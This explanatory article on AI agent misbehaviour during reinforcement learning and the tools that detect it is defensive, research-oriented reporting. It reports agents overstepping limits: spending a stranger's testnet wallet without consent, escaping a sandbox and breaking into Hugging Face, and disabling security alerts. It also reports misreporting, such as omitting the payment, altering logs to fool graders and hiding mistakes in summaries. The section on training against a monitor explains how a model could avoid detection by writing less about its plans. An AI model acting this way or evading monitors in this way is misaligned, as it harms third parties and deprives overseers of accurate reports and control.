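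Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model first tried and failed to get free test currency from the usual sources. It then wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, which work like master passwords, and checked 362 addresses until it found one with enough money. Its reasoning included the question "But using public known key/funds ethically?" and the conclusion that the funds were effectively abandoned and worthless, and it went ahead.

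The deployment succeeded, and the network charged its fees to the account. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model's final response "did not disclose" where the money had come from.

OpenAI found the case on 25 September, 91 days later, and published its account in October. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* says the discovery came during a review of earlier model activity. OpenAI concluded that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and act on that view without the owner's consent, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

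The transaction, the reasoning and the omission are all on record. Engadget also writes that the agent hid what it had done. It may have, but it may instead have left the payment out of its summary because it treated it as a detail, and the quoted reasoning contains no plan to conceal it. The news reports do not give the attempt's reward. If the grader checked only whether the contracts were on the network, the attempt passed, and the update reinforced both the programming and the search for someone else's money.

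### Does training on tools weaken refusals?

Training can also damage safety without rewarding any misconduct. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them to answer ordinary factual questions with a search engine. They used three Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. The reward depended on a correct answer and the right format, much as in Search-R1.

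They then gave the models 1,170 harmful requests, and a language model scored the replies. At first, training seemed to have little effect on refusal. Both versions of Qwen scored about 92 out of 100, and both versions of Llama scored 96 to 97. The trained models usually turned the request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering.

The difference appeared when a short instruction made the models search before they could refuse. Search safety was then up to 68.6% lower in the trained Qwen models than in the originals, and up to 69.6% lower in the trained Llama models. In the money-laundering example, the original model still made one safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three, each about a different stage of the crime.

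Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the earlier safety training. The reward favours queries that closely follow the question, because they tend to find the right answer, whereas safety training had taught the models to depart from the question when it was harmful. Over 200 training steps, the models answered more questions correctly while their searches became less safe. GRPO did more damage than PPO, and the researchers think this is because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

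Yang and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activations that affected how safe a query was. Shifting the original Qwen model along this direction raised its search-safety score from 36.1 to 64.5. Reinforcement learning had moved the models' queries towards the harmful end, to more than 2.5 times the original models' position. When they subtracted a penalty for this movement from the reward, search safety returned to its original level within 200 steps. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy and increased compute by only 0.3%.

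The researchers caution that commercial products may have other safeguards against harmful searches. But these models would have passed a standard refusal test, so a developer who trains a model to use a new tool should test how the model uses it as well as how it answers.

Reward hacking may also spread beyond the tasks where a model learns it. In Anthropic's simulated attack on an outside company, described in the previous section, the model deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking often attacked, while the production models refrained. This is good evidence of spread, although the models may have differed in other ways too.

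Useful training can also affect behavior outside the setting it was meant for. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. The company believes this training is why some of them began leaving messages for one another in shared files when the tool was switched off.

### What a log of calls contains

A log of tool calls records the tool name, inputs and result of each call, whatever the model later claims. An overseer reading it would see that o3 never took some of the actions it claimed, and would find the transaction missing from the wallet agent's report.

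The log is reliable only if software outside the agent's reach writes it. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to mislead automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A summary written by the model cannot replace such a log. According to The Paypers, in one of six other cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, GPT-5.6 Sol inserted instructions into task summaries to conceal its mistakes from users.

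A single tool call can carry out many actions. The wallet agent checked its 362 addresses with a script, so a log with one entry per tool call might contain a single command for all of them. An overseer could read the script, but code can also download more code or behave differently depending on its input. The overseer therefore needs records from the operating system and the network to find out what a program did. ROME's case required both network records and the agent's logs. The firewall recorded suspicious traffic but not its cause, which was in the agent's logs but had not led anyone to investigate.

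With server tools, which run on the model provider's machines, two companies each hold part of this evidence. If a shop's agent runs code this way, the provider has the network records but may not know what the shop's manager authorised, while the shop normally sees only the requests and results that the provider returns. Neither can easily tell alone whether a connection was both real and unauthorised. A shop that needs to check this could run the code tool itself or require the provider by contract to supply the records.

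Even a complete log does not show why an agent made a tool call. For example, a command that reads a project's version history looks the same whether the agent is tracing a bug or copying the answer.

### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and it often reveals the purpose of the action. The wallet agent's reasoning is the best evidence that it had considered whether it had permission, since the transaction alone could not show this. According to Pulse Augur, OpenAI compared monitoring methods in 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that reading a model's reasoning was far more effective than reading only its outputs.

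OpenAI has also used such a monitor on its own programming agents. A discussion of that work, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, notes that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, and more. One reader objected there that employee reports are a low bar. Employees report only what they notice, so the result doesn't show how much both they and the monitor missed.

A model can also do harm without having any bad intention that its written reasoning could reveal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A monitor that looks only for dishonest reasoning might miss this, but one that examines the effects of each call is more likely to catch it.

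### What tests before release can establish

A fixed set of tests shows whether a known fault has returned. OpenAI's tests measure, among other things, whether an agent ignores an explicit refusal, exceeds its permissions or misleads the user about an obstacle. Tests are less informative about rare faults. If a model passes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or an average of 1.5 failures a day for a shop that runs 500 tasks daily.

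A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better in them tended to do better in real use.

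After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack infrastructure outside their task, and found that ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt can reduce the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the product, but not about the underlying weights, which OpenAI also runs in research with much lighter instructions.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. The auditors keep changing the task and the environment, and they have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records. Because the auditors look for the worst case, their findings don't measure how often models do these things in ordinary use.

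Some faults will appear only after release. OpenAI has described using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong. This method can find problems the users didn't recognise. But it depends on a reaction of some kind, and the owner of the test wallet couldn't react because they were not in the conversation.

### Watching training as it happens

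Training records let an overseer see how a behaviour develops. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of past attempts and found the rise in probing described earlier. It also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during one training run, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. A chart of the total would not have shown this, so overseers should track severity as well as frequency.

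These trends were noticed only in hindsight. The critique *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the growing misbehaviour was not well hidden and that reasonable monitoring would have caught it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also judges the monitoring at the time inadequate.

Random spot checks would not have been enough. If one attempt in 10,000 contains a serious unauthorised step, a run of a million attempts would include about 100 such attempts, but someone who read 1,000 at random would have only a 9.5% chance of finding one. At this scale, software needs to read every attempt and choose which ones people should look at.

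OpenAI described its current system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* lists four layers, each more expensive than the one before:

- **Activation probes.** Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.
- **A reviewing model.** It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
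- **An investigating agent.** It reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code in isolation to test an explanation.
- **Automated research on sensitive work.** Software compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random sample guards against faults that the probes can't recognise. If the probes missed every instance of a fault that occurred 30 times, there would still be a 79% chance that the sample sent at least one to the reviewing model. Training runs for the most advanced models do not use the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewing model checks these runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

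OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own reconstruction, and its engineers already knew what the incident looked like when they improved the monitors.

A live case from September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation. Detection was much faster than in the wallet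 case, which took 91 days to find, but a case the monitors caught can't show how many they miss.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, but Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. For now, the public depends mostly on OpenAI for evidence about its training runs. The company has also said the cases it discloses aren't meant to show how often such behaviour occurs.

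### Comparing the fixes

The task with the missing time setting illustrates what different rewards would teach. The four attempts are the same as before, and the table gives their advantages under GRPO:

| Reward | Takes root access | Reports the obstacle | Each false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the correct time, however achieved | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0 for the shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for the shortcut | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
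| −1 for the shortcut, 1 for the honest report | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

Not rewarding the shortcut stops training from strengthening it but does not weaken it. A penalty weakens it but also encourages the false claims, because they now score better than the group's average. Only the last reward favours the honest report over everything else. However, a model may then learn to report obstacles on tasks it could have finished, so the designer has to know which tasks are impossible. OpenAI acknowledges that unstable infrastructure and the size of its training runs make this difficult.

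Checking the tasks more carefully addresses the problem earlier. ROME's developers run a known solution to confirm that a task is solvable, then have a separate model look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. They also pass successful attempts through four filters, from simple rules to expert inspection, before training on them. These checks should remove many opportunities for shortcuts, but they can't rule out behavior like the tunnel, which was unrelated to passing the tests.

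Safer environments limit the harm a model can do while it is still learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside virtual machines on an isolated network. Effective isolation would have prevented the wallet agent from spending anyone's money. However, isolation doesn't change what the model learns from the reward, and it can make matters worse if the developer leaves in tasks that need the internet. Those tasks become impossible, and OpenAI's models probed their surroundings most when tasks were impossible. A developer who cuts the connection should therefore remove or repair the affected tasks at the same time.

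Once a model has learned a bad habit, the remaining option is to retrain it. Alibaba's team built tasks with hidden security traps and wrote example solutions that avoided them, for use in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* describes this remedy but does not measure its effect on tunnels or mining.

In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

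When a habit is deeply ingrained, a company can also abandon the model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face incident and of models derived from it. Abandoning a model is the surest remedy but also the most expensive, which is another reason to catch the habit early in a run.

### Training against a monitor

OpenAI plans to use "alignment reward models" throughout reinforcement learning to discourage unsafe behaviour. These are monitors whose assessments change the reward. A long-standing worry about this approach is that the model being trained will learn to get good assessments without behaving better.

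Suppose an unauthorised shortcut succeeds with probability $s$ and honest work succeeds with probability $h$. A monitor detects the shortcut with probability $d$ and subtracts a penalty $K$ when it does. If the monitor raises no false alarms, training favours the shortcut when

$$s - dK > h$$

On an impossible task, $h$ is 0. With a shortcut that always works, a penalty of 2 and a monitor that detects 80% of cases, the average reward for the shortcut is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, so training discourages it. But the model can also raise its reward by lowering the detection rate $d$. If it stops writing about its plan and detection falls to 30%, the average reward for the same shortcut becomes $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Training then favours the shortcut, and the monitor is no longer of much use to the overseer.

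OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which penalising a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. Writing about its later work with Apollo, OpenAI said that trying to train out scheming could end up "teaching the model to scheme more carefully and covertly", according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*.

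There is also evidence that some pressure does little damage. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the company found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. This is weaker evidence than the 2025 experiment, because OpenAI hadn't set out to penalise bad thoughts and the accidental grading may have put little pressure on them. Staff at Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure in *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, but worried that companies lack the practices to prevent such mistakes before they affect several models.

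Yang and colleagues provide a more encouraging example with search queries. They penalised a direction in the model's activations, but judged the result by the safety of the queries. If the model had merely learned to disguise its activations, the queries would have stayed harmful. They became safer, at least over 200 steps in fairly small models. A longer run would give a model more time to learn to disguise its activations.

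These results don't rule out penalties, but it matters what evidence a penalty is based on. If the records are complete, an agent will find it hard to avoid a penalty for an action, such as opening a tunnel or spending from an account without permission, except by not taking that action, but it can avoid a penalty for what it wrote about its plans by writing less. Developers can therefore base penalties on logs of actions and keep the agent's reasoning out of the reward. They can also reserve one monitor for measurement alone. If the monitor used in training shows steady improvement and the reserved monitor doesn't, the model is probably learning to pass the training monitor's checks.

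A model's reasoning may become less informative even if developers don't train against it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater ability rather than to training against the reasoning.
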